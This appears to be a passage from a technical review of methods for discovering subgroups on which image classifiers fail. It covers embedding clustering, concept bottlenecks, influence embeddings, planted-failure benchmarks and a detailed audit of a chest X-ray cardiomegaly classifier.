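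*Identifying and Mitigating Model Failures through Few-shot CLIP-aided Diffusion Generation* (Chegini and Feizi, 2023) automates the search for unusual backgrounds that may cause failures. ChatGPT lists backgrounds in which an object rarely appears, CLIP picks the one that best fits each misclassified image, and Stable Diffusion generates images of the object against that background. Retraining only the last layer on these images raised accuracy on hard groups by about 21% across 40 models. Such a gain is evidence that the background caused the failures only if extra images with ordinary backgrounds help less.

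Chegini and Feizi also found that models of the same type failed on largely the same images, with overlap typically above 80%. A failure shared by many models probably comes from the images, their labels or training data the models have in common, so it's worth running a few other classifiers on the failing group before attributing the failure to the audited one.

Xing and colleagues' retraining result is stronger evidence about cause because they measured reliance on the suspected feature directly. With the strongest planted link, editing the view changed the classifier's prediction for 59% of images before retraining. After they retrained it with added copies of the training images in which the view was changed, this fell to 11.5%, about the same as without a planted link. Duplicating images with rare combinations of view and effusion did not have the same effect when the link was strong.

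### Explanations from inside the classifier

*CB-SLICE* objects more generally to auditing with an outside embedding model, arguing that explanations from such a model are detached from the classifier's own reasoning and so can be plausible but wrong. A description like "birds on water" comes from what CLIP recognises in the images, but the classifier may have responded to something else.

Its alternative requires a concept bottleneck model. The first part of this model predicts concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and the second part predicts the class from those concepts alone. An auditor can switch a concept on or off and see exactly how the class prediction changes. The method has three steps:

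1. Find the concepts that most affect the predictions on misclassified examples.
2. Cluster the misclassified examples by their scores on those concepts, favouring groups that share both true and predicted concepts.
3. Describe each group by the concepts whose change would most affect which group an example belongs to.

For the first step, let $\hat c_i$ be the predicted probability that concept $i$ is present, $\hat y$ the predicted class probabilities, and $\hat y_{i=1}$ and $\hat y_{i=0}$ those probabilities after switching the concept on or off. The concept's score is

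$$T_i = \hat c_i\, D(\hat y_{i=1} \,\Vert\, \hat y) + (1-\hat c_i)\, D(\hat y_{i=0} \,\Vert\, \hat y)$$

where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

In one example, the model misclassified a group of landbirds on water because of the background and the predicted size together. The background alone doesn't explain the errors, since the model got about 80% of all landbirds on water right. In the failing group, it had also wrongly predicted "medium size", and 94% of the birds with that label in the data were waterbirds.

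The method also had higher precision-at-10 than its rivals on four datasets with known failures. These figures are for concept bottleneck models with both parts trained together:

| Dataset | Domino | HiBug2 | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| CelebA | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Sums of two handwritten digits | 0.41 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

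The comparison with Domino is somewhat unfair because precision-at-10 uses the best-matching group for each failure, so a method that returns more groups has more chances to find a good match. Domino returned only four to seven groups here instead of its usual 25, while CB-SLICE returned eight to 15.

A bigger problem is that the concept bottleneck model is a different classifier with different failures. An ordinary network was 95.6% accurate on blond men in CelebA, but the concept bottleneck model was only 69.8% accurate. On outdoor cats, the ordinary network was 68% accurate and the concept bottleneck model was 38% accurate. A faithful explanation of the concept bottleneck model's errors could therefore describe a failure that the ordinary network barely has.

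InfEmbed explains an existing network through its training data. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, group test examples that are "wrong for the same reason", meaning that the same training examples influenced them. The influence of a training example $z'$ on a test example $z$ estimates how much the loss on $z$ would change if someone removed $z'$ and retrained the network:

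$$I(z',z) = \nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Here $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, and $H$ is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Computing the influence for every pair would be slow, so InfEmbed compresses each example into about 100 numbers whose dot products approximate the influences, then clusters the examples with k-means. It explains each cluster by listing its "opponents", the training examples that most increased the cluster's loss.

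On 1,235 classifiers with planted failures, InfEmbed beat Domino in eight of nine settings. For rare subgroups in photographs, InfEmbed's precision-at-10 was 0.65, compared with 0.40 for Domino. On an ordinary ImageNet network, InfEmbed put vine snakes and analogue clocks in the same failing group. The group's opponents, meaning the training images that most harmed the network's predictions on it, all contained clock hands, which look rather like thin snakes.

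An auditor still has to interpret the opponents. Wang and colleagues added an artificial mark to every training X-ray from one age group, then tested the network on unmarked images. About 80% of the opponents for the worst group carried the mark. But because every training image from that age group had it, the list couldn't show whether the mark or something else about the group caused the failures. The auditor would have to edit out the mark to tell.

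### What an outside auditor can use

The objection in *CB-SLICE* is sound, but an outside auditor often can't use either alternative:

| Method | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Matched comparison | Predictions, and labels for the other attributes |
| Edited or generated images | A way to submit new images to the classifier |
| Retraining | The training data and a way to train the classifier again |
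| CB-SLICE | Concept labels and a concept bottleneck model |
| InfEmbed | The classifier's weights and training data |

*UNBOX* (2026) needs less access to the classifier, since it uses only the output probabilities. It finds images that strongly activate a class, then has a vision-language model describe those images. Retraining with the resulting groups gave 88.6% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds, so the descriptions were good enough to guide a repair. The method can't be used on some commercial systems, because they return only a label.

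Even then, an auditor can submit pairs of images that differ in one feature. This largely answers the objection about detached explanations, because the auditor uses the outside model only to choose which feature to change, and uses the audited classifier's own predictions to check whether the change matters.

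## A worked audit of a chest X-ray classifier

On a chest X-ray, an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) casts a shadow that is too wide for the chest. In a 2026 audit, Bissoto and colleagues trained a classifier to detect cardiomegaly, searched for groups on which it did badly, and tried to repair one of the failures. They used CheXpertPlus, a version of CheXpert with much more information about each patient and image, so they could compare the discovered groups with groups defined by hospital records.

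### The average and the recorded groups

The team used 80% of the dataset's 223,228 X-rays for training, 10% for discovery and 10% for testing. The classifier, a standard ResNet-50, was 87% accurate on the test images but missed more than half of the enlarged hearts. These figures imply that about 15% of the patients had an enlarged heart, so a model that never predicted one would have been about 85% accurate.

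| Recorded group | Images | Accuracy | Sensitivity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All test images | 22,281 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Men | 13,134 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| Women | 9,127 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| Under 60 | 10,032 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| 60 and over | 12,229 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| White | 12,635 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| Black | 1,164 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Asian | 2,418 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
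| PA view (back to front) | 2,960 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| AP view (front to back) | 16,032 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| Side view | 3,287 | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Body mass index (BMI) above 40 | 711 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 5,454 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.82 |

The classifier's accuracy was lowest for patients with edema, at 0.80. Among groups defined by sex, age, ethnicity or view, the lowest accuracy was 0.83, for Black patients. The classifier detected a larger share of enlarged hearts in Black patients than in white or Asian patients. Their accuracy was lower because it also raised more false alarms, with a specificity of 0.89 compared with 0.94 overall.

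The classifier detected more enlarged hearts on PA images than on AP images. This difference has a physical explanation, since AP images magnify the heart. Radiologists prefer PA images for judging heart size for the same reason.

### The 15 discovered groups

The team embedded the X-rays with CLIP, shortened the embeddings with PCA, and fitted the label-free version of Domino's mixture model to them. This produced 15 groups, A0 to A14, each containing between 223 and 4,354 test images.

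To describe the groups, Bissoto and colleagues built a metadata profile for each one. They compared the share of images with a recorded attribute inside the group, $p_1$, with the share outside it, $p_2$, using an effect size called Cohen's $h$:

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}$$

If 50% of a group's images have an attribute and 35% of the other images do, $h$ is 0.30. If the percentages are 7% and 1%, $h$ is 0.34, because $h$ gives more weight to differences between small percentages. For age and BMI, the effect size was Cohen's $d$, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation. A profile included only attributes with an effect of at least 0.3 in either direction that was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

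The strongest associations were with how the X-ray was taken. Side views, AP images and PA images mostly fell into separate groups. Only three of 12 recorded medical conditions were associated with any group, and the only ethnic association was between Pacific Islanders and A10. These are some of the groups:

| Group | Description | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
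| A5 | Positive predictions | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| A10 | Positive predictions, PA view, pacemaker, Pacific Islander | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| A9 | Women, positive predictions, support devices | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| A2 | Side view, unknown | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| A6 | Unknown | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| A0 | High BMI, men | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| A14 | Support devices, unknown | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
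| A7 | PA view, unknown | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

These descriptions name what is unusually common in a group, so A0 also contains women and people of normal weight. Seven of the 15 descriptions include the word "unknown", and A6's contains nothing else.

### How much of the gap comes from the predictions

The paper's main result is that accuracy was as low as 0.61 in one discovered group but at least 0.80 in every recorded group. However, the classifier's predictions were used in forming the discovered groups but not the recorded ones.

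Out of 1,000 patients, about 150 have an enlarged heart. Based on its overall scores, the classifier flags about 70 of them and about 51 of the other 850. An auditor could therefore split the test images by prediction alone, without any embedding, and get two groups with accuracies of about 0.58 (positive predictions) and 0.91 (negative predictions). The 15 discovered groups cover nearly the same range, from 0.61 to 0.92.

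The same two percentages give the accuracy to expect in any group from its mix of positive and negative predictions. These estimates are approximate because they come from rounded figures:

| Group | Share predicted positive | Expected accuracy | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | 98% | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| A10 | about 44% | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| A9 | about 28% | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| A2 | about 12% | 0.87 | 0.83 |
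| A0 | about 5% | 0.89 | 0.89 |

A5 has the lowest accuracy in the paper, but its positive predictions are at least as reliable as the classifier's are overall. A10 also does about as well as its predictions imply. A9 and A2 fall four or five points short, slightly more than their three-point margins of error. They are better candidates for real weaknesses than A5, though the gaps are much smaller than the headline suggests.

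A5 also has a low AUC, the only significant AUC gap in the study. AUC doesn't depend on how common the disease is, so prevalence can't explain this gap, but selection by score could explain nearly all of it. A5 contains almost only images with high scores, which are harder to rank. Suppose the scores of healthy and sick patients follow two bell curves of equal width, placed to give an AUC of 0.86. A cut-off with a specificity of 0.94 then has a sensitivity of 0.49, close to the real classifier's 0.47. Among scores above that cut-off, the AUC is about 0.69, which is within the margin of error of A5's AUC (0.67 ± 0.03).

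The 2025 paper by Bissoto and colleagues contains a similar warning sign. The groups discovered in its skin-cancer data matched lesion colour and size well, but grouping the lesions directly by those features did not reproduce the large performance gaps. The predictions may have caused much of the gaps there too.

A0 is harder to dismiss because its false alarm rate is 5%, close to the overall 6%, while its sensitivity is only 0.10. Leaving high-scoring images out of a group should reduce both correct detections and false alarms, as in A14, where the sensitivity is 0.15 and the false alarm rate is 2%. However, the margins of error imply that A0 contains only about 36 patients with an enlarged heart, of whom the classifier found about four, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.24.

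Even if A0 is a real weakness, "men with a high BMI" may be the wrong description of it. The classifier's sensitivity was 0.48 for all men and 0.47 for everyone with a BMI above 40, no worse than its overall sensitivity. Sensitivity could still be lower for men who also have a high BMI, and the team could check this by measuring it for that group from the records.

Accuracy differed significantly from the rest of the test set in 11 of the 15 groups. The significance tests rule out chance as the cause, but they don't rule out the effect of using predictions to form the groups. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* compared clusters of X-rays with random groups that had the same sizes and the same mix of sick and healthy patients. AUC varied more across the real clusters, sometimes nearly twice as much. A similar control would help in the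 cardiomegaly audit, but the random groups would also need the same distribution of predicted scores as the real ones.

### A test with two planted artefacts

To check whether the method could find known groups, Bissoto and colleagues added two artefacts to copies of the X-rays: bright vertical lines and a hospital tag in the bottom-left corner. Each artefact appeared independently in 80% of the training images with an enlarged heart and 20% of those without, so a classifier could use either one as a clue. In the test images, each artefact appeared in half the images in each class, so neither indicated whether the heart was enlarged.

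The clustering method received no information about the artefacts, but it produced separate groups for all four combinations: neither, lines only, tag only and both. The classifier's accuracy on the purest groups was also close to its accuracy on the true groups. An auditor who knew only about the lines would have missed the much larger gaps caused by the tag. The 2025 paper varied the strength of the link from 60% to 80% and found that the gaps between images with and without lines grew as the link strengthened.

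This is good evidence that the method can find a strong, visible shortcut that nobody has recorded. It is weaker evidence that the method can find subtle failures, because CLIP can easily represent a tag that is in the same corner of every affected image.

### CLIP compared with BiomedCLIP

The team repeated the real audit with BiomedCLIP in place of CLIP. The lowest group accuracy was again 0.61, in a group with mostly positive predictions and an AUC of 0.67. This agreement only weakly confirms the failure, because both audits used the same classifier's predictions, which largely determined which X-rays were in the lowest-accuracy group each time.

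The descriptions differed more. Four of BiomedCLIP's groups, but none of CLIP's, were associated with lung findings such as pleural effusion or consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). BiomedCLIP also produced a group of older patients for whom the classifier's sensitivity was 0.17, but no group associated with BMI. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that the radiology reports used to train BiomedCLIP mention age more often than BMI.

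Again, the description may not identify the cause. The classifier's sensitivity for enlarged hearts was 0.45 among all patients aged 60 or over, so age alone can't explain a sensitivity of 0.17.

Both models also produced a group with pacemakers, PA views and many positive predictions. Pacemakers are visible in the images, so the agreement on them is more informative than the agreement on positive predictions. An auditor could use both models and prioritize the visible features found with both.

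### Pacemakers and the retraining test

A pacemaker is a plausible shortcut for a classifier that detects enlarged hearts, because many people with pacemakers also have heart disease. But the evidence that A10 is a pacemaker group is limited. Only 200 of the 22,281 test images had pacemaker labels, and A10 was small, so its profile may depend on a handful of labelled images. The team did look through the group and consistently saw pacemakers.

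They then retrained the classifier with groupDRO, a method that gives more weight to whichever group has the highest loss. The only group label was whether an image belonged to A10. They used the pacemaker labels only for the final test, where balanced accuracy on pacemaker cases rose from 70.0% to 73.2%.

The gain is too small to show that the repair worked. If the test set had 200 pacemaker cases, half of them with an enlarged heart, 3.2 points would be a net gain of about six correct predictions. A significance test comparing the two classifiers image by image would reach the 5% level if six predictions improved and none got worse, but not if seven improved and one got worse. Before the repair, the classifier's 70.0% on pacemaker cases matched its balanced accuracy on all patients, so it may not have done worse on pacemaker cases to begin with.

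*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025), a study of how the choice of groups affects such repairs, gives another reason for caution. In one experiment, the researchers trained classifiers to detect pleural effusion in chest X-rays and planted a link between effusion and pacemakers. The link held for 95% of patients of one sex and 80% of the other, so the classifiers performed differently on men and women.

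Grouping the training data by sex did not fix that difference. No matter how the sexes were weighted, the link still held for at least 80% of the weighted data, compared with 50% if pacemakers and effusion were unrelated. Grouping by both pacemaker and diagnosis worked much better, because the method could give more weight to the rare combinations. Grouping by pacemaker alone or at random tended to make performance worse.

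Like the pacemaker-only grouping, Bissoto and colleagues' label doesn't separate sick from healthy patients. A fair test would repeat the retraining several times with A10, with random groups of the same size, and with A10 split by diagnosis.

Editing the X-rays would test the suspected cause more directly. In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) created the pacemaker labels and a diffusion model that removes pacemakers from X-rays. They trained three cardiomegaly classifiers on data in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the X-rays with enlarged hearts also showed a pacemaker. Removing the pacemakers lowered the average predicted probability of cardiomegaly by 0.40 for the first classifier and 0.14 for the second. It made almost no difference for the third, whose training data had no link between pacemakers and enlarged hearts.

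The edits added some noise, changing the third classifier's individual predictions by an average of 0.12, up or down, so an auditor should look at the average change across many images. Running the same edited images through the audited classifier would show whether it relies on pacemakers.

### Two earlier X-ray audits

Jain and colleagues' error probe flagged an unusual number of AP images among patients without effusion. Their figures imply that, for these patients, the classifier raised a false alarm on about 18% of AP images and 9% of PA images. The two groups are defined by the recorded view, so the gap can't come from grouping on predictions.

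A hospital can't assume that a classifier errs in the same direction on AP images for every disease. For effusion, the probe ranked AP images as hard among healthy patients and easy among sick ones, as it would if the classifier treated the AP view as a sign of illness. Infiltration (a hazy area in the lung) showed a similar pattern, but it was weaker among healthy patients. For masses, AP images were hard among patients who had one.

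The other audit explained an earlier finding that X-ray classifiers performed differently for men and women even when the training data contained equal numbers of each. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause in classifiers for pneumothorax (collapsed lung). They added a layer that reduced the classifier's own features to 128 numbers, then clustered patients with and without pneumothorax separately. They ranked the clusters by Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label (0 or 1).

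The worst clusters had fewer chest drains than average among patients with pneumothorax and more than average among patients without it, as expected if the classifier used drains as a clue. Drains were also more common in men in parts of the data. In CheXpert, 23.0% of men without pneumothorax had one, compared with 14.7% of women.

Olesen and colleagues then compared AUC for men and women in CheXpert. The difference was significant on the ordinary test data ($p < 0.001$), but not after they made drains equally common in both sexes ($p > 0.1$). The second result is strong evidence that drains caused much of the gap, though it doesn't prove that the gap disappeared entirely. The test used drain labels instead of the discovered clusters, so bias in how the clusters formed could not affect it.

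They also found a possible new shortcut for atelectasis, in which part of the lung loses its air. Among patients without the condition, ECG wires appeared in 95% of the images they checked from the worst cluster and 10% of those from the best. Among patients with atelectasis, the figures were 50% and 99%. They labelled only 100 images per cluster, without a radiologist, and did not repeat the balancing test, so this explanation is less certain than the one involving drains.

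### What a hospital could do with the findings

Bissoto and colleagues propose assigning each new patient to one of the discovered groups and warning doctors when the classifier has done badly on that group. The right response to a warning depends on what defines the group.

Membership in A5 is little reason to treat a patient differently from others with a positive result. Across all patients, about four in ten of the classifier's positive results are false alarms, so a radiologist should check every positive result.

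**Patient characteristics.** Bissoto and colleagues suggest assessing heavier men and older patients manually, or recalibrating the classifier for them. The hospital should first measure sensitivity on those patients using its own records. If sensitivity is lower for them, a lower cut-off could catch more enlarged hearts but also raise more false alarms. If the classifier does badly only on the members of A0, flagging every heavier man would create extra work and still miss the members who aren't heavier men.

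**The view.** If an AP image gives an uncertain result and the patient can stand, the hospital can take a PA image. Otherwise, a radiologist should judge the heart's size while allowing for the magnification.

A hospital that suspects the classifier is using pacemakers or drains as a shortcut can compare error rates for patients with and without them, separately for sick and healthy patients. If the classifier raises more false alarms on healthy patients who have a pacemaker or drain and misses more disease in patients who don't, the hospital should ask the manufacturer to run an editing test and, if necessary, retrain the classifier. EU rules require manufacturers of medical devices to monitor their products' performance after sale. In the meantime, a radiologist should also check negative results for patients without a pacemaker or drain.

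For a group with no known cause, such as A6, radiologists can compare its images with others that received similar scores. CheXpertPlus includes written reports, so the auditor could also look for distinctive words in them, as Liu and colleagues did. If neither approach works, the cause may be something people can't easily see, such as sharpness or scanner noise, and the auditor could try clustering the images by their frequency content. The hospital can also keep the group as a test set for future versions of the classifier, as long as a new version's predictions don't change which images belong to the group.

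## How many failures the methods miss

The cardiomegaly audit turned up several groups to investigate. Another audit might turn up none, and how reassuring that is depends on how often the method finds failures that exist. Let $p$ be the chance, before the search, that the classifier has a serious failure, and let $d$ be the chance that the method would find it. If the method never raises a false alarm, the chance of a failure after an empty search is

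$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

Suppose $p$ is 50%. If the method finds 36% of failures, a search that finds nothing lowers the chance that a failure exists only to 39%. If the method finds 88%, the chance falls to 11%. The 36% and 88% detection rates come from published tests, and much of the difference between them comes from how the researchers built the tests.

Nobody has a complete list of a real classifier's failures, so most researchers plant failures and count how many a method recovers.

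### Domino's benchmark

Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases. Each has a dataset, a classifier trained on it, and labels for at least one group on which the classifier is at least ten points less accurate than elsewhere. They created the failures by choosing or altering the training examples:

- A rare subgroup made up between 1% and 10% of its class.
- In a mislabelled subgroup, between 1% and 30% of the labels were wrong.
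- For a spurious correlation, the class and an irrelevant attribute had a correlation between 0.2 and 0.8. If each appears in half of 1,000 images, a correlation of 0.6 means that 400 images have both, 400 have neither and 200 have only one.

Domino found 36% of the planted groups, and earlier methods found at most 23%. The cases were unevenly spread:

| | Spurious correlation | Mislabelled subgroup | Rare subgroup | Total |
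|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 520 | 287 | 177 | 984 |
| Chest X-rays | 176 | 30 | 15 | 221 |
| EEG recordings | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| All | 706 | 327 | 202 | 1,235 |

More than half of the cases are spurious correlations. Splitting the examples by confusion-matrix cell found these well in all three kinds of data, and in photographs it found them better than Domino's clustering did. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on a type of failure that an auditor can often find without clustering.

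Domino's clustering helped most with rare and mislabelled subgroups in photographs. Its precision-at-10 there was 0.639, about twice that of the next-best method. Eyuboglu and colleagues generally found rare subgroups harder to recover than the other two types across the embeddings they compared. Failures were also harder to find when the planted cause was weak.

### Failures that are fully known

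SpotCheck, the benchmark in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, uses synthetic images of simple shapes to avoid weaknesses that were not planted in the classifiers. It has 100 classifiers that detect squares, each with one to three planted failures and almost perfect performance on all other images.

SpotCheck also measures completeness, which precision-at-10 ignores. A returned group belongs to a failure if at least 80% of its images come from that failure. The method has found the failure if the groups belonging to it together contain at least 80% of its images. Suppose a failure covers 200 images and a method returns three groups:

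| Group | Images | Images from the failure | Belongs to the failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90 | Yes (90%) |
| B | 80 | 76 | Yes (95%) |
| C | 50 | 30 | No (60%) |

Groups A and B contain 166 of the 200 images, or 83%, so the method has found the failure. Without group B, the method would have covered only 45% of the images and missed the failure.

The team ran a similar test on photographs from COCO and lowered both thresholds to 50% because the task is harder. They tried to plant failures in 90 classifiers and kept the 65 that had learned every failure intended for them. Barlow, the only method in the table not mentioned earlier, fits a decision tree to the features of a network trained to resist adversarial changes.

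| Method | Failures found, shapes | False alarms, shapes | Failures found, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Even with the looser thresholds, the best method missed more than half of the failures planted in photographs. The SpotCheck paper warns against treating the rates measured on images of shapes as estimates for realistic images.

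The false alarm column gives the share of returned groups that match no planted failure. It leaves out classifiers for which the method found nothing, and the team couldn't compute it for COCO because some of the unmatched groups there may be real failures. An auditor shouldn't expect false alarms to be this rare, because when Johnson and colleagues tested people's descriptions of PlaneSpot's groups on an ordinary COCO classifier, about half were wrong.

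### What makes a failure harder to find

Every method found a smaller share of the failures as the number per classifier rose from one to three. Much of the problem was that methods merged two failures into one group. Most classifiers in Domino's benchmark have only one planted failure, which is the easiest case. If an auditor finds one failure but misses others, repairing it may make the classifier worse on the ones missed.

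Narrowly defined failures were also harder to find. In the COCO test, where a broad failure might cover all zebras and a narrow one only elephants with people, all four methods did worse on the narrow failures. Spotlight was an exception in the shapes test, but its results there depended strongly on its minimum group size.

The type of feature also mattered. All the methods were less likely to find a failure that depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the image.

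A method can miss a failure that it would find with better settings. The team had the advantage of tuning each method on 20 classifiers whose failures they knew. An auditor could do something similar only by planting failures of their own.

### Planted and natural failures

The SpotCheck team planted failures by mislabelling training images, and they consider it an open question whether such failures resemble natural ones. One difference is severity. Their classifiers were wrong on nearly every image in a planted group of shapes, whereas Jain and colleagues' age classifier classified 54% of old women correctly. A method that finds the severe planted failures could easily miss a milder one like this.

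Researchers can also plant a failure only if the dataset has labels that define it, so every failure in these benchmarks has a name and is usually easy to see. The discovery rates don't measure how often the methods find failures caused by something like scanner noise, which nobody has labelled and people may not notice.

Other features of the tests lower the rates. On photographs, a method may return a real weakness that the test doesn't count because nobody planted it. The COCO test also probably didn't use the best settings for each classifier.

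Zhang and colleagues, who developed GH-ESD, started from natural failures instead. They ran four object detectors and a segmentation model on about 12,000 images and pooled the errors. Three computer vision researchers studied these errors and defined 42 kinds of failure, half of them for detection. On the detection failures, precision-at-10 was 0.73 for GH-ESD, 0.63 for HiBug2, 0.31 for HiBug and 0.28 for FACTS. FACTS was at a disadvantage because it's designed for whole images, so the team had to mark an entire image as wrong if the detector made any mistake in it.

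The researchers also had a language model judge whether each method's descriptions covered the known failures. GH-ESD covered 90% and HiBug2 71%. Both rates are well above the best rate for failures planted in COCO photographs (48%), but they count only failures that three people noticed, so a method could miss others without lowering its score.

### Why scores differ between papers

Yu and colleagues reran several methods on the 886 cases from Domino's benchmark that are publicly available, all of them photographs. The table gives precision-at-10:

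| Method | Spurious correlation | Rare subgroup | Mislabelled subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 0.474 | 0.611 | 0.606 |
| Domino | 0.362 | 0.525 | 0.517 |
| Spotlight | 0.323 | 0.287 | 0.432 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.261 | 0.181 | 0.294 |

PlaneSpot came last on all three types of failure, although it had come first on shapes and COCO. Even with MCSD, about four or five of the top ten images were from outside the planted group.

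The score for one method on one dataset can also change greatly. On Waterbirds, Domino scored a perfect 1.00 in Zhang and colleagues' comparison but 0.53 on an ordinary network in *CB-SLICE*. One likely reason is a difference in the held-out data. The official validation set for Waterbirds breaks the link between birds and backgrounds, so it contains many waterbirds on land. *CB-SLICE* considered this a leak of information about the answer and drew its validation images from the training set, where such birds are rare. An auditor who doesn't yet know about the failure would also have few such images.

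*CB-SLICE* also measured the purity of the whole group, not just its top ten images. For Domino on Waterbirds, this purity averaged 5%. An auditor would have gotten a useful hint from the ten highest-ranked images, but would have learned almost nothing about the planted failure from accuracy measured on the whole group.

In each of these comparisons, the method that the paper introduced did best overall. Researchers may tune their own method more carefully or choose tests that suit it, so planting failures in the auditor's own data is a better test of a method.

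### Distinctions missing from the embedding

All the methods that search an outside embedding share a limit that better clustering can't remove. Let $S$ be 1 for members of a failing group and 0 for other inputs, and let $z$ be the embedding. If the embedding carries no information about the group, then

$$P(S=1 \mid z) = P(S=1)$$

for every $z$. Any region of the embedding space then contains about the same share of the failing group as the whole dataset. Suppose a dog classifier is 95% accurate on dogs facing right and 55% accurate on dogs facing left, and the embedding ignores direction. If half the dogs face each way, every cluster will have an accuracy of about 75%, so none will stand out.

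Orientation is a realistic example of a difference that an embedding can miss. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched two large image collections for pairs that CLIP places close together despite obvious differences. It kept pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2, an image-only model. People correctly answered 95.7% of simple questions about the differences, such as whether a dog faces left or right. GPT-4 sorted the questions into nine types of visual pattern.

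The study then tested image-text models on 15 pairs of each type. A model had to match both images in a pair to the right captions, which would happen 25% of the time if it guessed separately for each image. These are the results for the original CLIP and the two later models that did best:

| Pattern | CLIP | SigLIP | DFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | 13% | 27% | 20% |
| Presence of a specific feature | 13% | 20% | 27% |
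| State and condition | 20% | 53% | 73% |
| Quantity and count | 20% | 40% | 27% |
| Position and relations | 13% | 20% | 27% |
| Colour and appearance | 53% | 67% | 67% |
| Structure | 20% | 40% | 47% |
| Text | 7% | 20% | 13% |
| Viewpoint | 13% | 53% | 53% |
| Average | 19% | 38% | 39% |

CLIP's scores are low partly because the search selected pairs that CLIP confuses. The later models' scores are better evidence of a general weakness. With only 15 pairs per pattern, one pair changes a score by almost seven points, so small differences between models mean little.

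A bigger encoder won't necessarily solve the problem. A model with five billion parameters averaged 33%, less than SigLIP, which has under one billion. Higher image resolution didn't help much either. The study concluded that larger models and more training data helped with only two patterns, colour and condition.

Targeted training helps. *un²CLIP* (2025) fine-tuned several CLIP models to capture more visual detail, and they did significantly better than the originals on the same test. The auditor still has to check the distinction that matters for their classifier, because a better average doesn't show that the model captures it. *Eyes Wide Shut?* also predates SigLIP 2 and DINOv3, so its scores don't show how well those models would do.

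### Information that is present but hard to use

Image embeddings can contain information that CLIP fails to use when matching images with captions. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) tested whether CLIP represents which colour goes with which object. Half of its cluttered scenes contained an odd object, such as a red sphere among objects that shared its colour or its shape. Linear classifiers trained on the image embeddings could detect the odd object, but CLIP did poorly at matching the images with captions. The paper attributes the poor matching to poor alignment between images and text.

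The right tool therefore depends on how the embedding represents a distinction:

| In the embedding, the distinction is | Clustering | Probe | Text prompts and descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large and aligned with text | Can find it | Can find it | Can name it |
| Large but poorly aligned with text | Can find it | Can find it | May misname it |
| Small | Will probably miss it | May find it | Unreliable |
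| Absent | Will miss it | Will miss it | Will miss it |

A probe can give a large weight to a small difference, whereas clustering groups examples by whatever varies most. This may explain why the X-ray clusters in Bissoto and colleagues' 2025 study corresponded poorly to patients' age and sex, although Sourget and colleagues could predict both from medical embeddings. An auditor who relied on clustering could miss a failure on older women even if the embedding contained enough information to identify them. It's safer to measure performance on such groups directly.

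### Social biases in the embedding model

Eyuboglu and colleagues warned that CLIP's training on web data could bias an audit. They asked whether some underrepresented groups might be less likely to show up as error slices. That would be a serious flaw, because the audited classifier may do badly on the same groups.

*Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (2023) measured one such bias in 25 versions of CLIP. On average, they were 15 percentage points less accurate on photographs taken by blind and low-vision people than on photographs from the web. The gap ranged from 6.7 to 22.8 points, and no version was equally accurate on both. Some of this may come from differences in framing or image quality. The paper also compared types of object within one collection, which makes that explanation less likely:

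| Type of object | Accuracy, clean image | Accuracy, cluttered image |
|---|---|---|
| Not related to disability | 58.9% | 50.9% |
| Related to disability | 41.8% | 25.8% |
| Exclusively related to disability | 36.5% | 22.6% |

An auditor who used CLIP to label cluttered photographs would get the right name for about half of the ordinary objects but only a quarter of those related to disability. If the classifier being audited failed on disability-related objects, most of them would be under other labels.

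Clustering can hide the group too. Suppose a test set of 600 images includes 60 of guide canes, and the classifier is wrong on 50% of the canes and 10% of the other images. If the canes form one cluster, its 50% error rate stands out. If the embedding scatters them evenly over six clusters of 100 images, each contains five errors on canes and nine on other objects. All six clusters then have a 14% error rate, the same as the whole test set.

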